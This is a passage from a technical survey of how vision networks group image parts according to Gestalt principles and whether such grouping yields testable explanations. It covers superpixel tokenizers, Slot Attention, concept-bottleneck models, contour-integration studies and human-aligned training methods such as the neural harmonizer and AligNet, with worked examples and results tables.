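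Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of AI systems should be testable in the way scientific ones are. Their account of scurvy shows why a true explanation may still be too coarse. James Lind demonstrated in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave all its sailors a daily ration. Yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed for no known reason. The navy had been boiling the juice or storing it in copper, which destroyed much of its effect, and the failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C. Saying that a network made its decision "because of the animal" is like saying that sailors recovered "because of the lemons". The explanation is adequate as long as the predictions people draw from it come true. When they fail, a more specific explanation is needed, in this case one that refers to the animal's hide.

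Whether grouping gives explanations a good place to stop therefore depends on three questions of fact, on which the two sides expect different answers.

1. Do networks group as people do? Defenders expect networks to learn or be able to acquire human grouping. Critics expect the resemblance to break down on unusual images, because the network's similarities are not ours.
2. Do people understand such features better? Defenders expect people to describe them more accurately and predict more of the network's decisions. Critics expect the features to look familiar without improving anyone's predictions.
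3. Do explanations built from groups show what decided the category? Defenders expect the label to change when someone alters the group that the explanation cites, and in the way the explanation implies. Critics expect many cases like the cow's hide, where the explanation names the right group and the wrong reason.

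## Networks built to group parts of an image

A network that groups parts of an image needs a rule for which parts belong together. Superpixel tokenizers group the pixels before the transformer processes them. Slot-based networks repeatedly group learned features inside the network. Object-centric concept models name the groups and compute the category from those names. A person can look at the groups in all these designs, but the designs vary considerably in how much of the computation from groups to label a person can follow.

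### Superpixels in place of square patches

In a standard vision transformer, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels may contain half a leopard's ear and some sky, and its token mixes the two. *A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPiT, which replaces the patches with superpixels, connected regions of similar pixels, and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged.

SPiT starts with every pixel as its own region and an edge between each pixel and its neighbours above, below, left and right. The weight of the edge between two different regions u and v is the similarity of their average colours:

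w(u, v) = sim(μ_u, μ_v)

After the first round, every region also has an edge to itself, whose weight depends on its size:

w(u, u) = (|u| − m) / σ

Here |u| is the number of pixels in the region, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all region sizes at that stage. Each region v then selects the region with the highest weight:

v* = argmax w(u, v), over all u in N(v)

where N(v) contains the neighbours of v and, after the first round, v itself. All regions that a chain of such choices connects become one region. SPiT then computes new averages and repeats the process.

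In a row of five pixels with brightness 10, 12, 40, 43 and 90, the first two are each other's closest match, and so are the 40 and the 43. The 90 is matched with the 43, its only neighbour. The first round therefore leaves two regions, {10, 12} and {40, 43, 90}, with averages of 11 and about 58. The 90 joins a group it hardly resembles because every pixel has to merge with a neighbour in the first round.

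In later rounds the edge to itself can stop a region from merging. A region two standard deviations larger than average has a weight of 2 to itself, so it selects a neighbour only if that neighbour scores higher. A smaller region can still select it and join. An optional term favours compact shapes:

w'(u, v) = λ · 4(|u| + |v|) / P² + (1 − λ) · w(u, v)

P is the perimeter of the smallest box around both regions, and λ sets the weight given to compactness. Two regions that together fill a 4-by-4 square have a compactness of 0.25, while two that form a line of 16 pixels have a compactness of about 0.06.

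Aasan and his co-authors found that SPiT produces about as many tokens as a grid of patches when the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the patch width. For 16-pixel patches, that means four rounds, which reduce the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image to roughly 196 regions, dividing the number of regions by about four each time.

Since a transformer needs vectors of equal length, SPiT scales the box around each region to a fixed size and blanks out the pixels of other regions. It adds a histogram of pixel positions, which records the region's place, size and shape, and a histogram of brightness gradients, which records the region's texture. Without the gradient histogram, SPiT was less accurate than a transformer with square patches.

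The merging rule groups regions by colour similarity and connectedness. It has no term for good continuation, closure or symmetry, and common fate doesn't apply to a still image. If a branch hides the middle of a leopard, the two visible parts can't form one superpixel unless it includes the branch. Similarly, two dots on white paper can't form a group, however close they are, unless the group includes the paper between them.

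A person can check every merge, because the average colours, the region sizes and the weights of the rival edges fully explain it. Once attention mixes the tokens, a person can no longer trace the computation this way, and the superpixel outlines don't show what the label depended on. Aasan and colleagues claim that superpixels make attributions more faithful. They tested this by removing image regions and measuring how the prediction changed, and found a clear gain over LIME on one of their two measures.

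Two later designs improved the accuracy. In *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers*, Lew, Jang and colleagues (2024) took their superpixels from SLIC, an older algorithm that groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. A small convolutional layer gives each pixel a learned vector, and each superpixel's token combines the average and the maximum of its pixels' vectors. With 100 tokens, the smallest version of their model, SuiT, matched the accuracy of a transformer that used 196 square patches.

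SuiT still doesn't learn where to draw the boundaries, and neither does SPiT. Choosing the best neighbour is an all-or-nothing step, so training has no gradient by which to improve the choice. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues, in *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization*, presented a way round this, which they call ∂HT. A small convolutional network turns each pixel into eight learned numbers, and regions merge when these numbers are similar. Merging continues until the whole image is one region. ∂HT then goes back through the levels of merging and selects the division with the best balance between fit and simplicity, according to

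IC = −2 log L + penalty

where L is the likelihood of the pixel features if every region had one constant value plus random noise. Suppose splitting a region of 100 pixels would halve its variance. The first term then falls by 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The standard Akaike criterion charges 2 for each extra parameter, so the split is worth making. If the variance fell by only 1%, the gain would be about 1, and the region would stay whole. ∂HT estimates the number of parameters in its own way, which makes small regions more expensive.

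To let training influence the regions, ∂HT changes each pixel's colour slightly before the transformer receives it:

x̂ = x + Wf − x̄

Here x is the pixel's colour, x̄ is the average colour of its region, and Wf is an estimate of that average computed from the learned features f. If the estimate is exact, the picture doesn't change. But the label now depends on f, so a wrong label leads training to adjust the features, which changes the merges the next time.

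ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and their co-authors compare the following ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, for models of two sizes trained from scratch.

| Tokens | Small model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Square patches, DeiT | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Square patches, DeiT3 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| SPiT | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| SuiT | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| ∂HT | 80.0 | 83.2 |

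These figures come from different training recipes. When the team trained square patches and ∂HT in the same way, ∂HT scored 1.3 points higher in the base model and 0.1 higher in the small one. Superpixels therefore no longer reduce accuracy, but they do slow the network down. The small ∂HT model processed about half as many tokens per second as its counterpart with patches.

The learned similarity also makes the regions harder to explain. In SPiT, two average colours explain a merge. In ∂HT, the reason lies in eight unnamed numbers, so the critics can again ask in what respect two regions are similar. The convolutional network behind these numbers is hard to give up, because replacing it with a simple linear map lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The main experiments on ∂HT measure accuracy and segmentation and illustrate the regions with pictures, but they don't test whether anyone understands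 the model better.

The segmentation test used each model's tokens to outline the main object in a photograph. On one dataset, ECSSD, SPiT's outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 77.3%, compared with 71.2% for DINO, a transformer with square patches that was trained without labels. But DINO reached 77.2% after an extra step sharpened its edges, so most of SPiT's advantage on ECSSD seems to come from finer edges rather than from better identifying which parts of the image belong to the object.

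### Slots that compete for regions

Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced Slot Attention in 2020. It starts with a few slots, which are vectors drawn at random from a learned distribution, and updates them over several rounds. In each round it computes a match score m_ij between every token i and every slot j. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into the group assignment:

A_ij = exp(m_ij) / Σ_l exp(m_il)

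Each slot then moves to the weighted average of the tokens assigned to it:

s_j ← Σ_i A_ij v_i / Σ_i A_ij

where v_i is a vector computed from token i. The full method doesn't simply replace the old slot with this average. A small recurrent network combines the two, and a second small network adjusts the result.

In Slot Attention, the softmax makes the slots compete for each token. A token's weights sum to one across the slots, so a slot can gain a larger share of the token only if other slots lose some of theirs. In ordinary attention, the weights instead sum to one across the tokens from which a given token collects information.

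Suppose four tokens have the values 0, 1, 4 and 5, two slots start at 1 and 4, and the match score is the negative squared distance, m_ij = −(x_i − s_j)². Token 0 scores −1 with the first slot and −16 with the second, so nearly all of it goes to the first. Token 1 scores 0 and −9, so more than 99.9% of it goes to the first slot. Tokens 4 and 5 likewise go to the second slot. After one round the slots are at about 0.5 and 4.5, the averages of the two pairs, and further rounds hardly move them. If both slots had started at 2.5, each would have received half of every token and stayed at 2.5, a tie that random starting points prevent.

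So far the example contains only similarity. To add proximity, give each token a position p_i and each slot a position q_j, and let

m_ij = −(x_i − s_j)² − β(p_i − q_j)²

where β sets how much distance in the image counts. Place the tokens in a row so that similar values lie far apart:

| Value | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Similarity favours the groups {0, 1} and {4, 5}, while proximity favours {0, 4} and {1, 5}. Suppose the first slot starts on the token with value 1 and the second on the token with value 4. The token with value 0 then scores −(1 + 16β) with the first slot and −(16 + β) with the second, so the first score exceeds the second by 15 − 15β. If β is 0.5, the token joins the first slot, which groups it by similarity. If β is 2, it joins the second, which groups it by proximity. At β = 1 it is split equally between them. By symmetry, the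 token with value 5 joins the other slot in the first two cases and is also split equally at β = 1.

This resembles the experiments by Kubovy and his colleagues, in which the effects of proximity and similarity added up on a log-odds scale. They also add up in the example, because the logarithm of the ratio between a token's two weights equals the difference between its scores. But squared distance doesn't reproduce the human law of proximity. People's grouping depended on relative distances, so enlarging a pattern of dots should not change the grouping. Doubling every distance in the example quadruples the position term, and proximity may then outweigh similarity.

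Real Slot Attention computes the match score as a product of two learned vectors, without separate terms for value and position. After training, these vectors may encode colour, place, texture or anything else that helps. The method can therefore group by similarity and, through the position codes, by proximity. Unlike SPiT, it doesn't require the parts of a group to touch, so one slot can take both visible halves of the leopard behind the branch. It has no explicit mechanism for good continuation or closure, so these could influence a group only if the token vectors already encoded them.

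Slot-based models first succeeded on simple synthetic scenes, where the slots had to contain enough information to rebuild the image. By 2023, a model called DINOSAUR had extended the method to photographs by rebuilding the features of a pretrained transformer instead of the pixels. Later work on slots has relied heavily on such pretrained features. Ordinary transformers can also show some grouping without slots.

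Deng, Chen and Li (2023), in *Perceptual Group Tokenizer*, asked whether grouping could do all the work of a vision network. Their model has 30 layers and starts from small patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 3,136 tokens for a 224-by-224 image. In every layer, 256 group tokens, which play the part of slots, go through three rounds of assignment and averaging. The layer then passes the result back to the patches. Each patch i receives

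h_i ← Σ_j A_ij c_j

where c_j is the final vector of group j. A further small network transforms the sum, and the layer adds the result to the patch's old vector. Patches therefore exchange information only through the groups they share. Six separate heads form groups in parallel, each with its own learned projection, so the same patch can belong to one group by colour and another by position.

Deng and his co-authors trained the network without labels, froze it and then trained a single linear layer to classify ImageNet images. The best version reached 80.3% accuracy, slightly above the 80.1% of a transformer trained the same way with 8-by-8-pixel patches. In a smaller model, using six heads instead of one, with the same total number of groups, raised accuracy from 62.2% to 66.3%. The number of groups can also change after training, because the starting vectors are drawn at random. A model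 trained with 256 groups per layer still reached 72.1% with only 32.

The groups are easy to inspect in principle. In the pictures that Deng and colleagues chose, some groups cover an apple, a jar, its handle and the background, and others cover a camel's legs, its hump and a person. In the first layer, one head seems to group by light and colour and another only by location. But a single photograph produces 7,680 maps (256 groups in each of 30 layers), and the maps do not show which groups affected the label. A final attention step also combines all the groups into one vector of 2,048 numbers, which is what the classifier receives.

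The paper lists interpretability among the model's advantages but supports this only with pictures. It also acknowledges that the model's groups differ from those of human vision and that some look fragmented. It suggests that the training method may be the cause, since people learn from a world of moving objects while the network learns from altered copies of still photographs. If so, the network may need common fate, the grouping of things that move together, to help it learn the other grouping principles.

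Clustering-based feature extraction uses a simpler version of the same cycle. In Context Clusters, which Xu Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, an image is a set of points with a colour and a position. The network spaces cluster centres evenly over the image and assigns each point entirely to the most similar centre:

c(i) = argmax_j sim(x_i, z_j)

It averages the points in each cluster, weighted by their similarity to the centre, and then adds a share of that average back to every point:

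x_i ← x_i + F(r_i g_c(i))

where g_c(i) is the average of the point's cluster, r_i is a weight that grows with the point's similarity to the centre, and F is a learned linear map. Hard assignment gives cleaner maps than the softmax, since every point has exactly one cluster. The fixed centres are a disadvantage, because the grid determines where clusters begin whatever the picture contains.

In 2024 Guikun Chen and colleagues proposed feature extraction with clustering (FEC), which alternates between forming clusters and updating the pixels from them. People can view the cluster assignments in every layer and see which pixels the network treated alike, but the similarity behind those assignments again depends on learned features without names. Chen and colleagues' description of the forward pass as fully transparent is therefore too strong. Like Slot Attention, these networks implement grouping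 by similarity and, to some extent, proximity, while good continuation and closure depend on what the features have learned.

### From groups to named concepts

None of these designs identifies what a group depicts. A concept bottleneck model first computes scores for named concepts, such as "fork" or "pelican", and then uses only those scores to predict the category, usually through a weighted sum. Most such models score the whole image at once. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) presents OCB, which also scores each object separately.

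OCB works in three stages, and only the last needs training. First, a pretrained model proposes boxes around objects. OCB discards boxes that are too small, too large, too uncertain or too similar to a better one, and keeps at most k of the rest. Second, a method called SpLiCE describes the whole image and each cropped box with a few weighted words from a large vocabulary. It approximates the CLIP vector of the image or crop as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. Third, OCB combines the word weights and passes them to a linear layer, which predicts the category.

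OCB can combine the scores in several ways. Suppose "pelican" scores 0.8 for the whole image, 0.7 for one box and 0.6 for another. The maximum is 0.8, which doesn't depend on how many pelicans there are. The sum is 2.1. Counting the scores above zero gives 3 for two pelicans, because the count includes the whole image. OCB can also place the lists end to end without combining their scores, but the linear layer then has many more weights to learn.

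To test the model on more than the presence of objects, the team built COCOLogic from annotated photographs in the COCO dataset. Its ten categories, such as "Pair of Pets", are defined by logical rules about objects, including their number or absence. OCB reached 68.8% on COCOLogic, compared with 58.8% for the same kind of model without objects and 60.0% for a second model without objects that could use as many concept scores as OCB. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as deserts and mountains, using objects added only half a percentage point.

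Part of the gain on COCOLogic comes from the source of the boxes. The best result used Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, where people had marked the objects that define the categories. With boxes from SAM, a general segmentation model, accuracy was 62.4%, only 2.4 points above the fairer comparison. Accuracy on COCOLogic also fell when more than three objects were used, probably because a false or repeated detection can break a rule about how many objects appear. Small crops also produced unreliable words.

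OCB does not explicitly implement any Gestalt principle. Mask R-CNN groups what people have labelled as one object in its training data, which is closer to the theory of grouping by past experience that Wertheimer opposed. The groups are also only boxes, so a crop of the leopard includes some of the branch.

A person can read the words for each box and the weight of each word in the final sum, but can't see how CLIP arrived at the words. Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. OCB can also undo the grouping when it combines the scores. Adding them across boxes brings back the superposition catastrophe of the red apple and the green pear. Only separate lists avoid this, but they were generally less accurate than the sum or the maximum, a trade-off the paper acknowledges.

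The paper supports its claim of interpretability with examples. In one, the boxes add a fork and a wine glass that the description of the whole image missed, and in another they reveal a second pelican. These examples show what an explanation looks like, but the experiments don't measure whether it helps people predict the model's behavior.

*Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) starts from slots instead of boxes. Slot Attention groups the features of DINOv2, a pretrained transformer, into slots, which the paper calls "uninterpretable". The paper's model, D-OCB, turns each slot into a new vector with a separate block for every kind of concept, such as shape or colour. Training discourages correlations between the blocks, and a small classifier assigns a concept name to each. The output is a list of statements such as color(obj1, red). A separate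 logic program then applies rules to these statements.

CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of computer-generated scenes in which misleading combinations, such as a shape that always has the same colour, occur in the training images but not in the test images. An ordinary convolutional network scored 100% on the training images but 70.3% on the test images. D-OCB, with concept labels for 5% of the training images, scored 98.2% in training and 97.0% in the test. With labels for only 1%, its test score averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs.

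A network can put an image in the right category and still describe its objects wrongly. On the related CLEVR scenes, with 5% of the labels, D-OCB named the size, shape and material of objects correctly at least 95% of the time but the colour only 75.4% of the time. If these errors were independent, all four names would be right for about 68% of objects. A wrong colour doesn't affect the category if the rule for that category doesn't mention colour. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the names are correct, which is one part of interpretability, but not whether people can use them.

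Photographs were harder. On images of skin lesions, with 15% of the labels, the average accuracy of the concepts was 73.4%, and the diagnosis was right in 64.2% of cases. Two of the four concepts were the patient's age and sex, which aren't parts of the image. According to the paper, the user also has to set the maximum number of slots in advance, and compressing each slot loses the fine detail that textured images need.

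### Gestalt relations as logical rules

A logic program can also use groups themselves as terms. For example, "every group contains a red triangle" becomes

∀g [group(g) → ∃o (in(o, g) ∧ red(o) ∧ triangle(o))]

This means that every group contains at least one red triangle. A person can check such a rule line by line if the program also defines what counts as a group. For example, a proximity rule could group two dots if they are less than 5 mm apart. A row of dots with alternating gaps of 3 mm and 12 mm would then divide into pairs, as it does for people. If the picture is enlarged to twice its size, the gaps become 6 mm and 24 mm. People still see pairs, but the rule no longer groups any dots. Grouping each dot with its nearest neighbour solves this problem, and is SPiT's merging rule with distance in place of colour. But both rules either group two dots or don't, whereas people shift gradually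 from seeing rows to seeing columns as the spacing changes.

A logic program can in principle express any Gestalt principle, including those that superpixels and slots lack, if it receives the necessary facts. Sha, Kersting and Dhami point out in *Gestalt Vision* that neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, usually pass the logic program only labels and bounding boxes for separate objects. Closure and good continuation depend on contours, which may be lost before the reasoning begins.

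The ELVIS benchmark directly tests rules about groups. It contains more than 3,000 tasks on proximity, similarity, closure, continuity and symmetry. In each task, a model sees three images that follow a hidden rule and three that don't, then sorts six new ones. Some of the negative images keep the right colours and shapes but scatter the objects to remove the grouping. Others keep the grouping and change the objects. A model that uses only the grouping or only the objects' features should therefore make mistakes. The large vision-language models are also told which principle the task is about. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

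| Model | Proximity | Similarity | Closure | Symmetry | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The first model is an ordinary vision transformer. Sha and colleagues trained a new classifier for it on the six examples of each task. It scored near chance, but this doesn't prove that it can't group, because six images are very few for learning a rule this way. The failures of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, are more informative. It did better when groups had many members. In a set of tasks where dots formed large circles, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00 for the circles with the fewest dots and 1.00 for those with the most. With few dots, several groupings are plausible and there is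 less evidence for choosing between them.

Sha and co-authors conclude that vision systems need neuro-symbolic mechanisms. But all five models they compare are neural networks, so the scores show room for improvement but not that logic would provide it. ELVIS is well suited to testing whether it would, because the rule behind every task is known. Researchers could compare that rule with the one a logic system learns, as Müller and Holzinger do for Kandinsky Patterns, and so check the system's explanation as well as its answer.

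## Networks trained towards human perception

Researchers can also keep a standard architecture and change what they train it to do. They can train a network to detect contours or fill in hidden parts of a picture, tasks that directly involve Gestalt principles. They can also train it to rely on the regions that people find important, or to judge which objects are similar as people do. These two tasks do not directly involve Gestalt principles, but they may still make the network's decisions easier to explain.

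### Linking edges into a contour

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested good continuation with 512 by 512 pixel images. Each image contains 256 small striped patches, called Gabor elements, in a slightly irregular grid. In half the images, 12 of the elements line up along a path. Each of these images has a counterpart in which the same 12 elements keep their positions but point in random directions, so a network can tell the two apart only by the alignment of the elements.

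The team trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to decide whether an image contained a contour. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. With random weights, no layer exceeded 60%, and after training on ImageNet the best layer reached 68%. The team then fine-tuned the network by training all its weights further on the contour task, and the best layer reached 94.3%. Two newer architectures reached at most about 69% without fine-tuning.

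Doshi and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned network used good continuation or relied only on elements being close together and pointing in similar directions. They shifted the contour elements sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels, about half an element's width. Neighbouring elements stayed close together and kept similar directions, but they no longer formed a smooth line. Accuracy fell almost to chance, which is good evidence that the network was using good continuation.

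One factor behind this ability is the gradual growth of receptive fields, the parts of the image that can influence each unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they are 195 pixels wide. The team built four variants with the same number of layers and filters but much smaller receptive fields, then fine-tuned them in the same way. They compared these with an AlexNet that had received only half the usual ImageNet training, so that better object recognition could not explain its advantage.

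| Receptive field in last convolutional layer | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Contour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pixels | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| 17 pixels | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| 31 pixels | 54.5 | 61.8 |
| 33 pixels | 53.9 | 70.7 |
| 195 pixels (half-trained AlexNet) | 50.2 | 89.3 |

The elements are about 32 pixels apart, so a unit with an 11-pixel receptive field can't compare two of them. Later layers in these variants combine information from the whole image, but that hardly helped the two networks with the smallest receptive fields. The network apparently has to link neighbouring elements first and then combine the links over larger and larger areas.

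The table also supports the second premise of the case for grouping, that a network can reach the right label without parts that people see. The variants with receptive fields of 31 and 33 pixels recognised objects slightly better than the half-trained AlexNet, although they were much worse at linking edges.

The other factor is the curvature of the contours used for fine-tuning. In an experiment with people, each trial showed two images in succession, and participants chose the one with the contour. The analysis covered 78 people and 1,000 pairs of images, in which the path turned by between 15 and 75 degrees from one element to the next. People made more mistakes as the turns became sharper. For the network, the team measured how strongly it distinguished the images in each pair:

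d = (r_present − r_absent) / √2

Here r is the activity of the network's "contour present" unit for the image with or without the contour. The team then correlated d with the percentage of people who chose correctly for the same pair.

An AlexNet fine-tuned on a broad range of curves had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's answers, and it detected sharply curved contours better than people did. Another, fine-tuned only on turns of 20 degrees, had a correlation of 0.77, close to the limit of about 0.79 set by the reliability of the human data. The team didn't train any network on people's answers, but they found the best angle by comparing 16 versions with those answers, so the match is less impressive than a prediction made in advance would be. However, the best angle was also close to 20 degrees when they used other layers.

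A network can therefore become better than people at grouping while grouping less like them. This is a disadvantage for explanations, because a person may not see the contour the network relies on.

In Grossberg's model, bipole cells complete a contour by combining signals from both sides along a line. AlexNet has no connections between units of the same layer, and information passes through it in only one direction. Doshi and colleagues conclude that contour detection doesn't require connections within a layer, but they don't deny that the brain uses them. They also don't suggest that people learn to see contours by practising this task.

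They also tested an effect called uncrowding. People can easily judge whether two short lines are offset from each other. A shape around the lines makes this harder, but adding more copies of the shape makes it easier again, presumably because the shapes group with one another and leave the lines on their own. VGG-19, another convolutional network, performed at chance with any surrounding shape until the team fine-tuned it. It could then show the human pattern, but only about two of eight training runs did so clearly, and about one failed to learn.

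Even the successful networks don't provide groups usable in an explanation. AlexNet's output indicates only whether a contour is present, and the team needed a separate attribution method to see which elements had contributed.

### Filling in hidden parts

Li and colleagues studied masked autoencoders, networks that learned only to fill in missing parts of photographs, without labels for contours. One test used dots arranged symmetrically about a vertical axis. When the researchers hid one dot and moved its mirror image up or down by as much as 12 pixels, the network moved the reconstructed dot too. The reconstruction became weaker when they disturbed the surrounding symmetry, so the network was using the whole arrangement and not simply copying the other dot.

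Li and colleagues tested whether such completion depends on the objects in the training images by continuing to train two copies of the same network. They trained one copy on 100,000 photographs and the other on "texforms" of those photographs, which keep much of the texture and some of the coarse form but break up the objects. Both copies then had to complete the missing edges of Kanizsa squares, including versions with curved sides. On a scale where 1 means that the reconstructed edges completely match the expected ones, the copy trained on photographs scored 0.516 on average, and the copy trained on texforms scored 0.263.

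Another test used partly hidden figures that could be completed in two ways, by continuing the nearby edges or by following the pattern of the whole figure. If one arm of a cross is hidden, continuing the nearby edge gives a straight side, while making the figure symmetrical restores the arm. For a circle with bulges, the two completions are a smooth arc and another bulge. The table gives the average squared difference between each network's reconstruction and each completion, so a lower number means a closer match.

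| Figure | Further training on | Nearby edge continued | Symmetry restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Cross | Texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |
| Circle with bulges | Photographs | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Circle with bulges | Texforms | 0.022 | 0.122 |

After training on photographs, the network restored the arm of the cross but showed hardly any preference for the circle. After training on texforms, it continued the nearby edge in both figures. The organisation of the training images therefore affects which regularity the network follows, as expected if human perceptual grouping reflects the structure of natural scenes.

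The experiment provides limited evidence of how Gestalt principles arise. Both copies started from a network that already completed contours, so the results show how training can weaken this ability, not how the network first acquired it. The researchers report variation between figures but not between training runs. They defined the expected completions themselves rather than asking people to complete the same figures. Their tests don't isolate closure, because opening gaps in a surrounding contour also changes how much of the line is visible.

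Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible. The part that reconstructs the image has 128 attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms working in parallel. Switching off the 32 that seemed most important for contours raised the reconstruction error from 0.056 to 0.081. When they left the heads on but broke the alignment of the contour, the error was 0.082. None of the 16 most important heads for contours were among the 16 most important for the shape of the Kanizsa edges. This makes it unlikely that a single component handles all Gestalt grouping and could serve as a simple explanation of it. But it doesn't prove that the network has a separate mechanism for each principle, because the tasks also differed in their images and measurements.

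### The regions that people find important

A network can also learn which parts of a photograph people consider useful for recognising an object. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) calls its method for this the neural harmonizer. Most of the human data came from ClickMe, a game in which a person selects important regions of a photograph. The game reveals these regions to a network, which tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. The players' combined choices give a map of how likely people were to select each pixel.

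ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs. A smaller dataset, Clicktionary, covers 200 and comes from a version of the game in which a second person tries to recognise the object. Players tended to select the faces of animals and the parts of tools that show their use, such as the blade of a shovel. The maps record these deliberate selections, not eye movements, though they are sometimes treated as a record of where people look.

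To get a comparable map from a network, Fel and colleagues computed how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's output. They measured agreement by correlating the ranks of the pixels in the two maps, then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% means the network agrees with people as closely as the two halves of the players agree with each other.

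Among 84 networks, DenseNet121 had the best agreement, at 38%. Agreement was lower for more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, had 22% agreement. Only 42 networks did better than the average of all ClickMe maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture. Fel and colleagues suspect that the newer networks gained some of their accuracy from shortcuts in ImageNet, such as the typical background of an object.

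The harmonizer adds a penalty for disagreement to the usual training:

L = λ₁ Σ_i ‖ z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺ ‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's map and φ is the human map. P_i shrinks and blurs a map further at each level i, so the maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function z subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. L_class is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

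Suppose a picture of a leopard is divided into four regions, the head, flank, tail and branch. People select only the head, giving the map (4, 0, 0, 0), while the network relies only on the branch, giving (0, 0, 0, 4). Each map has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Subtracting the average, dividing by the standard deviation and setting negative values to zero gives (1.73, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1.73). The penalty at this level is the distance between them, 2.45. If the network's map were (400, 0, 0, 0), the penalty would be zero, because only the relative importance of the regions counts.

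Fel and colleagues trained four networks in this way, applying the penalty only to photographs with ClickMe maps. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 4%. Two convolutional networks improved similarly, while a third, EfficientNetB0, agreed with people much more but gained little accuracy. Agreement also improved on the Clicktionary images, which the team hadn't used for training. Greater agreement with people therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in networks of this size. The team did not train a model as large as CLIP this way.

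Agreement rises partly because the training directly rewards it, using the same kind of map as the evaluation. A further experiment is a more independent test. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in 200 photographs, and 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. The networks classified the same images. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the image. But the revealed pixels were those that Clicktionary players considered important, and harmonisation had trained the network to favour similar regions. We don't know whether the network would also resemble people when other parts of the image are visible.

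*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents this work under the heading "Harmonizing Human and Machine Explanations", which treats the maps as explanations. But like the group maps of the two cow classifiers, these maps don't show what about a region mattered. Harmonisation would help with classifier B, which relies on the grass, but it might not help a classifier tell a cow from a cowhide rug. A map of important pixels also doesn't show which pixels belong together. If a photograph shows two leopards, the map may highlight both heads without assigning either to a body.

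### What people judge alike

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) trains networks on people's judgements of similarity. Its method, AligNet, starts with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. The remaining two count as the most similar pair. AligNet uses the same human choices as Mahner and colleagues, from the THINGS dataset. They come from 12,340 people and cover pictures of 1,854 objects.

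A network represents each picture i by a vector x_i, and the similarity S_ij of two pictures is the dot product of their vectors. For pictures i, j and k, the probability that the network chooses the pair a and b as the most similar is

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose the pictures show a leopard, a tabby cat and a leopard-print sofa. The similarity is 2 between the leopard and the cat, 1 between the leopard and the sofa, and 0 between the cat and the sofa. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the sofa is the odd one out with a probability of 0.67. A network that relied more on texture might give the leopard and the sofa a similarity of 2 and the two animals a similarity of 1. It would then choose the cat as the odd one out with a probability of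 0.67.

AligNet first fits a teacher to the human choices. The teacher is SigLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that THINGS contains too few images to retrain such a model directly, because it would fit those images too closely and lose many of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore left SigLIP's weights unchanged and learned only a linear adjustment of its vectors:

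x' = Wx + b

A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so pictures with similar vectors before the adjustment usually have similar vectors afterwards. To account for disagreement between people, a separate statistical model estimates how likely they are to choose each pair, and the teacher learns these probabilities instead of single choices. If people are divided over whether a penguin belongs with a fish or a sparrow, the teacher should give the two pairs similar probabilities. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and differences between people limit the best possible score to about 66.7%.

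The teacher then produced far more judgements than people could have. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's adjusted vectors. They formed ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another. The teacher computed the three probabilities for each triplet. No person judged these triplets, so the students may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

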